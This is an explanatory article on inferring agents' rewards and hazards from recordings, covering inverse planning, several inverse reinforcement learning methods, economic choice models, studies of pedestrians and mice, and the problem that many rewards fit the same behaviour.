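# Inferring goals, rewards and dangers from unlabelled recordings of agents

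## What would it mean to learn goals and dangers by watching?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants, and what it is trying to avoid, from a record of its behaviour. People do this constantly and mostly without effort. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have each built mathematical versions of it. Interest in having machines do it has grown as video has accumulated online, since very little of that video is labelled with what anyone in it wanted.

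Suppose a silent film, shot from above, shows a small figure on a tiled floor. A berry lies on the far side, and one tile on the direct line to it is darker than the others. The figure sets off, turns aside just before the dark tile, walks around it and eats the berry. What could a watcher learn from this?

Several explanations fit the film. The most natural is that the figure likes berries and the dark tile is bad for it. But the tile may be a solid block that the figure could not have crossed. The figure may have a habit of turning left at that point, or it may have been heading for that corner anyway and found a berry there. More films would help rule out some of these explanations, especially films with the tile or the berry somewhere else. The length of the detour also helps. If the figure could have crossed the tile and plans well, crossing must be at least as bad for it as taking two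 extra steps.

The "meaning" of a thing in a recording is used here for its worth to the observed agent, which is the person, animal, robot or program being recorded. It does not depend on the thing's name, such as "berry", or on the watcher's own taste. For example, a pond is a hazard to a wheeled robot but home to a duck, so someone who understood a film of the duck would rate the pond as valuable to it. When the observed agent is a program, "wants" is shorthand for a rule of rewards that accounts for what the program does.

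### States, actions and rewards

Most of the research describes such scenes as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state or step a number for how good or bad it is for the agent. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

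*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the scheme with golf. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The transitions are uncertain, more so for difficult shots, and every shot has a reward of −1. In the berry film, the state is the figure's position and whether the berry is still there, and the actions are steps to neighbouring tiles. The watcher wants to know the rewards.

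A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take action $a$ in state $s$. The best policy makes the expected discounted total

$$E\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\, r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\right]$$

as large as possible, where $r$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The total that an agent can expect from a given state onwards is the value of that state. Value and reward can come apart. The tile next to the berry pays nothing in itself, but it is valuable because the berry is one step away. A ledge may be harmless to stand on and still have a low value because of the drop beside it. An agent that steers around something may therefore be avoiding the thing itself or what tends to follow it, and one film will seldom settle which.

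### Copying a route and explaining it

The simplest way to learn from a recording is behaviour cloning, which does not use rewards. It trains a network to give high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each state, so it needs recorded actions. It is also fragile. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that one wrong move can take the clone into a state that no demonstration covers, where its training does not show it what to do. A clone of the figure in the berry film would have learned to turn left in front of a certain tile, and may well still turn left there if the berry is moved to another corner.

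Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards and learns a policy by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with cloning, using the example of an expert's routes through a city. A clone learns which way the expert turned at each junction, whereas a system that infers that the expert is trying to save time and avoid tolls can plan a new route when a road closes.

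Economists have long cared about this difference because governments often change the conditions under which people make choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past sales alone are not enough to work out what drivers would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and then computed how they would buy and trade cars at other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The method assumes that people were already choosing well by their own standards. Summarising past sales doesn't require that assumption, but it is little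 help in predicting the effects of a tax that nobody has tried.

### Where the problem came from

In computer science, Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the problem in roughly its present form. The watcher is given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. A film supplies only the behaviour, so the agent's sensations and the physics have to come from somewhere else.

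Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, followed with three algorithms, the last of which works from a finite set of observed paths. Their first motive was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a model of how animals and people learn, researchers need to find out what the rewards are. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The second motive was to build a machine that does a job well by learning the reward from someone who already does it well. Ng and Russell immediately faced the problem that many different reward functions fit any given behaviour.

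The practical motive has since led to sizeable systems. Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and the routes it recommended improved by 16–24% on the developers' measure of quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. Road trips are a favourable case for IRL because the recorded route shows every turn and the map shows where each turn leads.

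Psychologists have also studied how people infer goals by watching. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of simple moving shapes, and the viewers saw characters with intentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that people explain such behaviour with a principle of rationality, expecting an agent to pursue its desires efficiently, given its beliefs. György Gergely and colleagues proposed in 1995 that infants use a simpler version that leaves out beliefs. In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, turned the idea into a calculation. They called it inverse planning, by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics, and considered it close to IRL. Their main objection to conventional IRL was that its reward functions had too little structure to match the goals people attribute to agents, which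 concern particular objects and include subgoals and preferred routes.

### What "without labels" can leave out

Researchers describe many systems as unsupervised, or as learning without labels. "Without labels" can mean that the recordings come without the agent's actions, without rewards, or without names for the goals and hazards. Most systems lack one or two of these and rely on the rest.

A video doesn't record an agent's actions, which is easy to overlook because it seems to show them. When a person teaches a robot by moving its arm, the robot can log its joint angles, which are states, and its joint torques, which are actions. A video of somebody opening a jar contains no torques. Learning a task from recordings without actions is called learning from observation. If an agent moves across a tiled floor, two successive frames nearly determine which move it chose, though an agent that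 slipped looks much like one that stepped. In 2005, Baker and colleagues handled the missing actions by summing over every move that could have produced each observed change, weighting each move by how likely an agent with a given goal would be to choose it. The observer in their method doesn't need recorded actions, but does need to know which moves exist and where they lead.

Knowing how agents move can make their goals much easier to infer. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares neural networks that predict an agent's destination from its path with a Bayesian calculation that uses the true model of how the agents move. With the whole path visible, the calculation identified the right goal 93.1% of the time, while the best network did so 55.56% of the time. The agents took nearly the shortest routes, so anyone who knew the movement rules could rule out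 almost every other destination.

A recording without rewards has no score or label for how well the agent is doing. A recording of a game with the score on screen does not qualify, and neither does a set of recorded robot attempts labelled as successes or failures.

Names for goals and hazards are the hardest labels to eliminate because they can enter indirectly. The 2005 model of inverse planning is given the likely goal points in the room, so it doesn't have to discover them from the recording. Selecting recordings can also label them. If someone fills a folder with a thousand recordings of people making tea, the system is learning from examples already grouped by what they have in common. The method in *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) learns from demonstrations that include neither actions nor rewards, but it still moves information between expert and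 non-expert data, which somebody had to separate.

The video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and craft tools, makes the bookkeeping visible. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, list what earlier agents used:

- VPT learned from about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, with every key press logged, and then from reinforcement learning.
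- Dreamer V4 uses both expert actions and a reward.
- Pan-4B learned from 500,000 hours of internet video but still needed 2,000 hours of labelled actions.
- LAPO and LAPA invent their own codes for whatever changed between two frames, and then tie the codes to real controls with action labels or rewards.

*ELA* (2026) likewise mixes action-free video with a smaller set of robot recordings that include the commands.

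Mirror, a system built by Ryu and colleagues, goes further. One network generates a video of how the task should continue from the present view, and a second guesses which key presses would produce the next frame. The agent tries them, and the second network learns from what happened. Mirror uses no rewards or expert actions, but its planner is given the task as an input, and for one set of tasks the researchers tuned the planner on human demonstrations of each. The agent also plays the game itself, so it does more than watch. No part of the system has to work out what the players in the videos were trying to do.

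### Four tests of an inference

After a system has watched many films like the one with the berry, we can check in four ways whether it has learned what berries and dark tiles are worth.

We can test what a system has learned by asking it to predict what the observed agent will do in a new layout. Baker and colleagues gave sixteen people a test like this in 2005, using animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse ran straight to the cheese, and in the other it went through a particular unmarked spot on the way. The first film was the same in both conditions and was consistent with either behavior. The viewers then judged which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place, and those in the second condition grew more confident of the roundabout path with every film. To test whether a system has learned about a hazard, the most informative layouts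 change how far the agent must go to avoid it. For example, if avoiding the dark tile now takes twenty steps, we can check whether the system expects the figure to cross it.

The next check is to extract a reward function and use it to train a new agent, which has seen no recordings, by trial and error. If the agent learns to eat the berries and avoid the tile, the reward function contained the information about the goal and the danger.

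Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes could read an agent's current subgoal from deep in a six-layer network trained on goal-directed behaviour without annotations. A full test also requires altering the internal state and checking whether the output changes to match, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

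Finally, one can ask the system what the agent is trying to do. *MindZero* (2026) uses a grid world in which a person picks up one coloured block and carries it towards another. The system sees part of the path and must say which two blocks the person means to join.

In practice, a system can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the reasons matter especially for dangers. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes two standard results about predictive models. A model may forecast future observations well and still drop distinctions that matter for reward or for choosing actions. And training a model only on what happened does not by itself teach it what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. In the berry films, nobody steps on the dark tile, so a system could forecast every detour perfectly without any estimate of what the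 tile does to those who cross it.

A reward can likewise train an agent without explaining why the observed agent acted as it did. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is $\log \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of how often the observed agent took that action in that state. An agent that chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value will reproduce the observed behaviour exactly under this reward. But the reward only reflects what the observed agent usually did, so if a doorway it used is later bricked up, the new agent will keep trying to walk through it.

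Fu and colleagues (2018) found a milder form of this failure in a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned from demonstrations with recorded actions. One method produced a training signal that depended on how the original body worked, and its ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two legs. With a reward designed not to depend on the body, the ant learned a new crawling gait. Conversely, a correct reward will still predict behaviour badly if the observed agent has not noticed the tile, because prediction also requires knowing the agent's beliefs and typical mistakes.

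In the subgoal experiment, probes did worse on networks trained beyond 100,000 steps, so more training did not keep making the goals easier to read. When a simple probe fails to find a goal, the network may not represent it, or may represent it in a form the probe cannot read. Kim's list of the field's common measurement errors includes treating probes or good video prediction as evidence of planning.

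Question answering is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason. A language model can say that lava is dangerous because it learned this from thousands of texts, and it would give the same answer without the recording. It is fairer to ask about a dark tile that the model hasn't read about. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. In the block world, a system may infer the person's intention correctly but fail to match the words of the question to the right coloured squares. *MindZero* therefore tests assistance separately from question answering. To help, a system has to infer the goal quickly enough to act while the person is still working.

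## How can a reward be worked out from observed behaviour?

Nearly every method for inferring rewards contains a planner, a program that computes good behaviour from a reward function and a description of the world. The watcher proposes a reward, runs the planner to see how an agent with that reward would behave, and compares the result with the recording. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose among them.

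### Inverse planning

The simplest version is the inverse planning of Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, which has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses about what the agent wants or avoids, and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each hypothesis, use the planner to compute how likely the agent would be to act in each possible way.
3. Look up the probability that each hypothesis gave to what the agent actually did.
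4. Multiply that number by the prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule. If $h$ is a hypothesis and $b$ is the observed behaviour,

$$P(h|b)=\frac{P(b|h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(b|h')\,P(h')}.$$

The second step needs some assumption about mistakes. If the watcher assumed that agents always take the best option, one stumble would be enough to rule out the true hypothesis for good. The usual assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better options more often but not always:

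$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the agent's choices follow these values. With $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it almost always takes the best option. With $\beta=1$, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Since only the product of $\beta$ and $Q$ matters, large rewards pursued carelessly produce the same behaviour as small rewards pursued carefully. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, for instance by giving each step a reward of $-1$.

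Suppose that in the film of the figure, the berry and the dark tile, the short route to the berry takes three steps and crosses the tile, while the long route takes five steps and avoids it. Each step gives a reward of $-1$. Crossing the tile adds either $0$ or $-10$, and the watcher considers these equally likely before seeing the film. The berry gives the same reward by either route, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For simplicity, the figure picks a whole route at once, using the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$.

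If the tile is harmless, the long route costs 5 and the short one 3. The figure then takes the long route with probability

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-3}}=0.12.$$

If the tile is dangerous, the short route has a total reward of $-13$, and the probability of the long route rises to $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-13})=0.9997$. The film shows the agent taking the long route, so with even prior odds, the probability that the tile is dangerous is $0.9997/(0.9997+0.12)$, or 0.89.

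The answer depends heavily on how rational the watcher takes the figure to be:

| Rationality | Chance of long route if tile is harmless | Chance of long route if tile is dangerous | Probability of danger after one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.9997 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

A careless figure often takes detours for no reason, so one of its detours is weak evidence. The watcher would need to see five to be as confident as after one detour by the more rational figure.

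The result also depends on the prior. If the watcher had expected only one dark tile in ten to be dangerous, the detour at rationality 1 would raise the probability of danger to just 0.48. A crossing would be far stronger evidence than a detour, because a fairly rational agent sometimes wastes two steps but hardly ever accepts a penalty of 10 to save two steps. A watcher who began with even odds and saw the figure walk straight over the tile would put the probability of danger at about 0.0004.

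The calculation only compares the hypotheses on the list. Suppose we add a third, that the tile is a solid block the figure has to go around, and give all three equal priors. After the detour, danger and the block each have a probability of 0.47, and harmlessness has 0.06. The two-hypothesis version put danger at 0.89 and could not show that a block would explain the detour equally well.

### Maximum margin

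A watcher can check two hypotheses by hand, but a reward function can assign any number to each of thousands of states. IRL methods search this larger space, where some of the answers are useless. If every state has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so the recorded behaviour is trivially optimal. Brown lists other useless answers in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, such as any constant reward.

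Ng and Russell's answer, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, was to look for a reward under which the observed agent's choices are better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. If $a_s$ is the action that the agent takes in state $s$, their objective for a fully known policy is to maximise

$$\sum_s\Big[Q(s,a_s)-\max_{a\neq a_s}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|r(s)|,$$

with an upper limit on the size of the rewards. The bracket is the gap between the chosen action and the next best. The last term penalises rewards that differ from zero, so it favours explanations in which only a few states matter.

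This version needs to know what the agent does in every state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to work from recorded paths. They were thinking of tasks such as driving on a motorway, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but doubted that they could write down the right weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ their weights. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

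$$\mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad \text{value of }\pi=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Their algorithm keeps a growing list of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots$ and alternates between two operations. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin $t$:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E\geq w\cdot\mu(\pi_j)+t\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \|w\|_2\leq 1,$$

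where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The loop stops when no weights give the expert a noticeable lead.

In the berry film, let the features be steps taken, dark tiles crossed and berries eaten, and let the film end when the figure eats the berry or after 20 steps. The figure's totals are (5, 0, 1). The list starts with a policy that takes the short route, with totals (3, 1, 1). The widest margin comes from weights proportional to the difference, which is (2, −1, 0). Because the observed route was longer and both routes end with a berry, this first guess implausibly implies that the figure enjoys walking, dislikes the dark tile and doesn't care about berries.

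The best policy under this reward is to wander about until the film ends, with totals (20, 0, 0). Once this policy is on the list, the weights must give the filmed behaviour a higher total reward than wandering. The new solution is about −0.05 per step, −0.99 for the tile and +0.14 for the berry. The best policy is now to walk around the tile and eat the berry, as in the film, so the algorithm stops.

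The final weights imply that crossing the tile is as bad as taking about 20 steps, but nothing in the film supports that figure, since any penalty above 2 steps would have produced the same walk. Abbeel and Ng are clear that their guarantee concerns performance. If the feature expectations match, the learner does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, whatever the true weights are. This is useful for building a robot driver, but much less useful for finding out how dangerous the tile is. The algorithm needs only the states that the expert visited, not the expert's actions, but it also needs a model or simulator of the world in which to train new policies.

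Margin methods assume that the expert's behaviour earns clearly more reward than any alternative. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2010, arguing that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the feature list always misses something the expert cared about.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir dealt with noisy experts in 2007 by extending the calculation for the dark tile to whole reward functions. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior $P(r)$ over rewards and assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert. For recorded pairs of states and actions $D$, it computes

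$$P(r|D)\propto P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_r(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_r$ denotes the values that follow from reward $r$.

There are too many possible rewards to sum the right-hand side over all of them, so the program takes a random walk through them, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from some reward and proposes a small random change. If the changed reward is more probable given the data, the program moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the changed reward's probability divided by the current reward's. The unknown normalising constant cancels in that ratio. After many rounds, the visited rewards form a sample from the posterior. The method is slow because each proposal requires a new run of the planner.

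The result is a spread of possible rewards instead of a single best guess, which is especially useful for judging dangers. Suppose the watcher thinks the dark tile's penalty could be anything from 0 to 20, with equal probability. After one detour at rationality 1, the chance that the penalty is below 2 falls from 10% to 3%, but the chance that it is above 10 rises only from 50% to 56%. The detour is therefore good evidence that the tile is bad, but almost no evidence of how bad it is. A margin method would have returned one number for both questions. Brown mentions that this kind of uncertainty can be used to decide which demonstration to request next and to judge whether a robot has already seen enough.

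Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's older algorithm gives the single most probable reward under an implicit prior that most rewards are close to zero.

### Maximum entropy

Matching the expert's feature expectations still leaves a choice, because many policies can have the same totals. Some of them do strange things that happen to average out correctly. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 that one should pick the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The idea is to commit to nothing that the data do not require. In its 2010 form the problem is

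$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

Where actions have certain results, the solution gives each whole path a probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, with $R(\tau)$ the total reward along path $\tau$. Solving the problem is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. To improve its weights, the program computes how often an agent with the present weights would encounter each feature, and then applies

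$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(\mu_E-\mu_w),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the model's feature expectations and $\alpha$ a small step size. If the expert encounters a feature more often than the model does, its weight goes up.

In the berry film example, the reward for each step is fixed at −1, and the program first assumes that the tile is harmless. The model then crosses the tile on 88% of trips, but the figure in the film never does, so the program lowers the tile's reward. It lowers the reward again in every later round, because the model always has some chance of crossing. By the time the tile's reward reaches −10, that chance is 0.0003 and the changes are tiny, but they never stop. The inferred reward for something that everybody avoids therefore depends on when the programmer ends the training, or on what penalty keeps the weights small.

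Maximum entropy differs from Bayesian IRL in how it divides probability among equally good paths. For example, the left road at a junction might go straight to the goal while the right road soon forks into two lanes, with all three routes equally good. Bayesian IRL gives left and right a probability of 1/2 each, so each lane gets 1/4. Maximum entropy gives each of the three routes 1/3. It does this by replacing the value of the best next action with a "soft" maximum, $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is higher where there are more good options. Rawat and Rust consider the bias towards paths with fewer branches a defect of Bayesian IRL.

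The 2008 version made the modelled agent too fond of risk because it took the entropy of whole paths, including the part due to chance events in the world. In effect, it could give extra weight to lucky outcomes as though the agent had chosen them. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. This matters for hazards such as a slippery ledge, which is dangerous because the agent does not choose whether it slips.

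Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL. In its original form, it needs a full list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, but just ten variables with a hundred values each make $10^{20}$ states.

### Training a reward to separate expert from learner

Adversarial methods avoid the list of states by sampling. They train two networks against each other. A discriminator looks at pairs of states and actions and estimates whether each came from the expert or from a learner. The learner receives higher rewards when it fools the discriminator, so it gradually comes to act like the expert. Ho and Ermon's version from 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), has the objective

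$$\min_\pi\max_D\ E_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate that the pair came from the expert and $H$ is the entropy of the learner's policy. At first the learner in the berry world blunders across the dark tile. The expert never does, so the discriminator learns that a figure on the dark tile is probably the learner, and the learner starts losing reward there.

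GAIL needs no transition probabilities, but the learner has to practise in the world or in a simulator, so it can't learn from watching alone. Once the learner has become a perfect copy, the best discriminator also can't be used to recover the reward, because it outputs 1/2 for everything and the training signal that taught the learner to avoid the tile has disappeared.

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator in 2018 so that a reward would be left over at the end. In their adversarial IRL (AIRL), which produced the reward that transferred to the injured "ant", the discriminator has the form

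$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The term $g$ is meant to be the reward itself, and $h$ absorbs the value of being in a good position, such as the tile next to the berry. Rawat and Rust set out when this separation provably works: actions must have certain results, and the reward must depend only on the state. Otherwise it is approximate. Learning when actions are not recorded requires further changes to these methods.

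### The same model in economics

Economists derived the Boltzmann formula in a different way, well before computer scientists took up IRL. Daniel McFadden developed it for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, which economists call dynamic discrete choice.

In Rust's model the agent makes no mistakes. Each time it chooses, every option has an extra reward, positive or negative, that the agent knows and the observer does not. The agent takes the option with the highest total, $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the hidden reward. If the hidden rewards are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices the observer sees have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. The rationality parameter is then one divided by the scale of the hidden rewards. At rationality 0.1, the hidden rewards in the berry film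 have a standard deviation of about 13 steps, which is more than the tile's penalty, so one detour is uninformative.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model and maximum-entropy IRL are equivalent. With matching scales, both lead to the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so no one could distinguish them from any number of recordings. They differ only in how they explain the apparent randomness. Suppose the figure takes the long way around a harmless tile. In Rust's model, it had a private reason, such as a patch of sun on that side. In maximum-entropy IRL, it places some value on varying its choices. Bayesian IRL treats the detour as an error. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policies, which is a fair complaint if one reads the maximum-entropy formula as a description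 of how people think.

The choice between these explanations doesn't affect predictions of what the figure will do next in the same world, but it matters to anyone who wants to help. A helper who thinks the detour was an error would steer the figure onto the short route. If Rust's explanation is correct, the figure would then miss the patch of sun.

### Pedestrians in surveillance video

In all of these examples, we wrote down the true reward ourselves. For real recordings, there is no known true reward to compare the inferred one with, so researchers need other checks.

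*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) applied maximum-entropy IRL to 92 surveillance videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked to a car, left a car or passed through. The videos did not record actions, so the researchers divided the ground into cells and treated each move from one cell to the next as an action. An existing program labelled each part of the scene as one of nine things, including grass, pavement, sidewalk, building and car. The reward was a weighted sum of these labels and of distances to them. The recordings had no rewards attached, but the objects in them were labelled and the videos were sorted by activity.

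The learned weights favoured sidewalks over the paved car park, even where cutting diagonally across would have been quicker. The predicted paths also kept some distance from cars.

The main check was prediction. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the data and measured how probable it made the remaining paths, given where each person started and ended. They scored this as log-loss per step, where lower is better. A random walk scored 2.197, the logarithm of 9, which is equivalent to guessing evenly among nine moves. A model that counted which way people had gone from each cell did hardly better, at 2.152, because there were too few paths to cover the cells. A model that used the same kinds of scene features but looked only one step ahead scored 1.935. The model using the inferred reward scored 1.594, equivalent to guessing among about five moves. Some of this lead comes from knowing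 the destination, which the other models could not use.

Kitani and colleagues also tried the weights from each scene in the other, which is a better test of whether the system had learned preferences or routes. In the first scene, weights from the second did slightly worse than the scene's own, with an average distance from the true path of 10.4 pixels against 9.9. In the second scene, weights from the first did better than the scene's own, at 7.5 pixels against 9.0, probably because the first scene had supplied more training paths. In a third test, the researchers hid the destination. For most activities, the predicted path stopped getting much closer to the real one once the system had seen about 30% of the walk.

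These checks support the claim that people in both places preferred sidewalks, but they do not show why. Pedestrians may use sidewalks because they fear cars, because the ground is smoother or because everyone else does, and the same weight would fit all three explanations. A car park closed to traffic would help separate fear of cars from the other reasons, but neither scene included one.

### Mice with changing motives

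Animals are a harder test because they can't say what they want, and what they want changes during the recording. Earlier researchers fitted rewards to the behaviour of pigeons, seabirds, rats and the worm *C. elegans*, usually assuming one fixed reward for everything the animal did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, a method that allows the reward to switch. SWIRL assumes that an animal is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of changing mode depends on the current mode and the animal's location. The reward can also depend on where the animal has just been.

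The program has to find the modes and the rewards together, which it does by repeating two steps. First, it uses its current rewards to compute how probable each mode is at each moment of the recording. Then it uses those probabilities to adjust the rewards, and the rules for switching between modes, to make the recorded moves more likely.

Their main data came from ten thirsty mice that had roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 positions, one of which held a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The program received the sequence of positions and the moves between them, but not the location of the water or the entrance. Three modes fitted the data best. The reward was high at the water port in the first, at the entrance (which the researchers call "home") in the second, and nearly everywhere else in the third, which they named "explore".

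In the explore mode, leaving the port was worth 1.0 to a mouse already there and staying was worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits how the port worked, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting there.

Ke and colleagues checked the method in four ways:

- They first ran it on a simulated animal in a 5 × 5 grid, with home and water rewards that they had set themselves. Only the full version, with both kinds of dependence on the past, recovered these rewards accurately.
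- They held back 20% of the mouse recordings. The full version made these more probable than simpler versions did, and much simpler models with a single reward did worst.
- They compared the inferred modes with the known layout. Visits to the port consistently came near the end of stretches that the program had assigned to the water mode.
- In a second set of recordings, of mice wandering around an empty arena, they compared the inferred rewards with measured levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlations for the five modes ranged from 0.04 to 0.48.

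The match with the water port is the most convincing of these, because the experimenters knew independently that the mice were thirsty and where the water was. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it gives little evidence about whether they hold for mice. The dopamine result is weak, since even the best correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

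The empty arena also shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence for an inferred reward. There, the state was what the mouse was doing, such as grooming or sniffing, and the action was what it did next. A reward for every such pair has as many entries as a table of how often one behaviour follows another, so it could predict well just by restating the animal's habits, much like the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$ in the previous section. The "explore" mode in the labyrinth raises a similar doubt, because a reward for being almost anywhere may just cover the behaviour that the water and home modes fail to explain.

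Other groups have used much the same checks. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) starts with simulations in which the researchers know the reward, then moves to real mice. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied mice catching crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. They inferred a small set of objectives that the hunting mice switched between, and rewards that changed gradually as the labyrinth mice learned. Their models predicted held-out actions and also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating long stretches is harder than predicting one action at a time because small errors add up.

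## What does behaviour leave undetermined when the agent makes no mistakes?

More recordings would remove some of the doubts about the mice, but not all of them. Suppose the watcher of the berry film had unlimited recordings that included every action the figure took, and knew that the figure pursues its reward correctly. The watcher could then measure exactly how often the figure takes each route, but many reward functions would still fit, including some in which the dark tile is dangerous and some in which it isn't.

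### A dangerous tile or a pleasant flower

As before, a penalty of 10 for crossing the tile makes the three-step short route worth −13 and the five-step long route worth −5, so the long route is better by 8. But perhaps the tile is harmless, and the figure takes the long route to pass a flower worth 10 to it. The short route is then worth −3 and the long route 5, so the long route is again better by 8.

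The Boltzmann formula depends only on such differences. With a rationality of 1, the figure takes the short route on about one trip in 3,000 under either explanation. A reward of 4 for the flower and a penalty of 6 for the tile would produce the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

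Filming a longer detour doesn't help. If the long route takes seven steps, it is better by 6 under both explanations. A more useful change is to add a third route, which takes five steps and passes neither the flower nor the tile:

| Explanation | Short route | Long route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tile costs 10 | −13 | −5 | −5 |
| The flower is worth 10 | −3 | 5 | −5 |

If the tile is dangerous, the figure divides its trips almost evenly between the long route and the third route. If the figure likes the flower, it takes the third route about once in 22,000 trips.

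This test assumes that the bare floor of the third route is worth nothing to the figure, apart from the penalty for each step. If that route had an attraction worth 10 that we had missed, a figure with no fear of the tile would also divide its trips evenly.

### Potential shaping

The flower and the tile are a special case of a general ambiguity. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward function to

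$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

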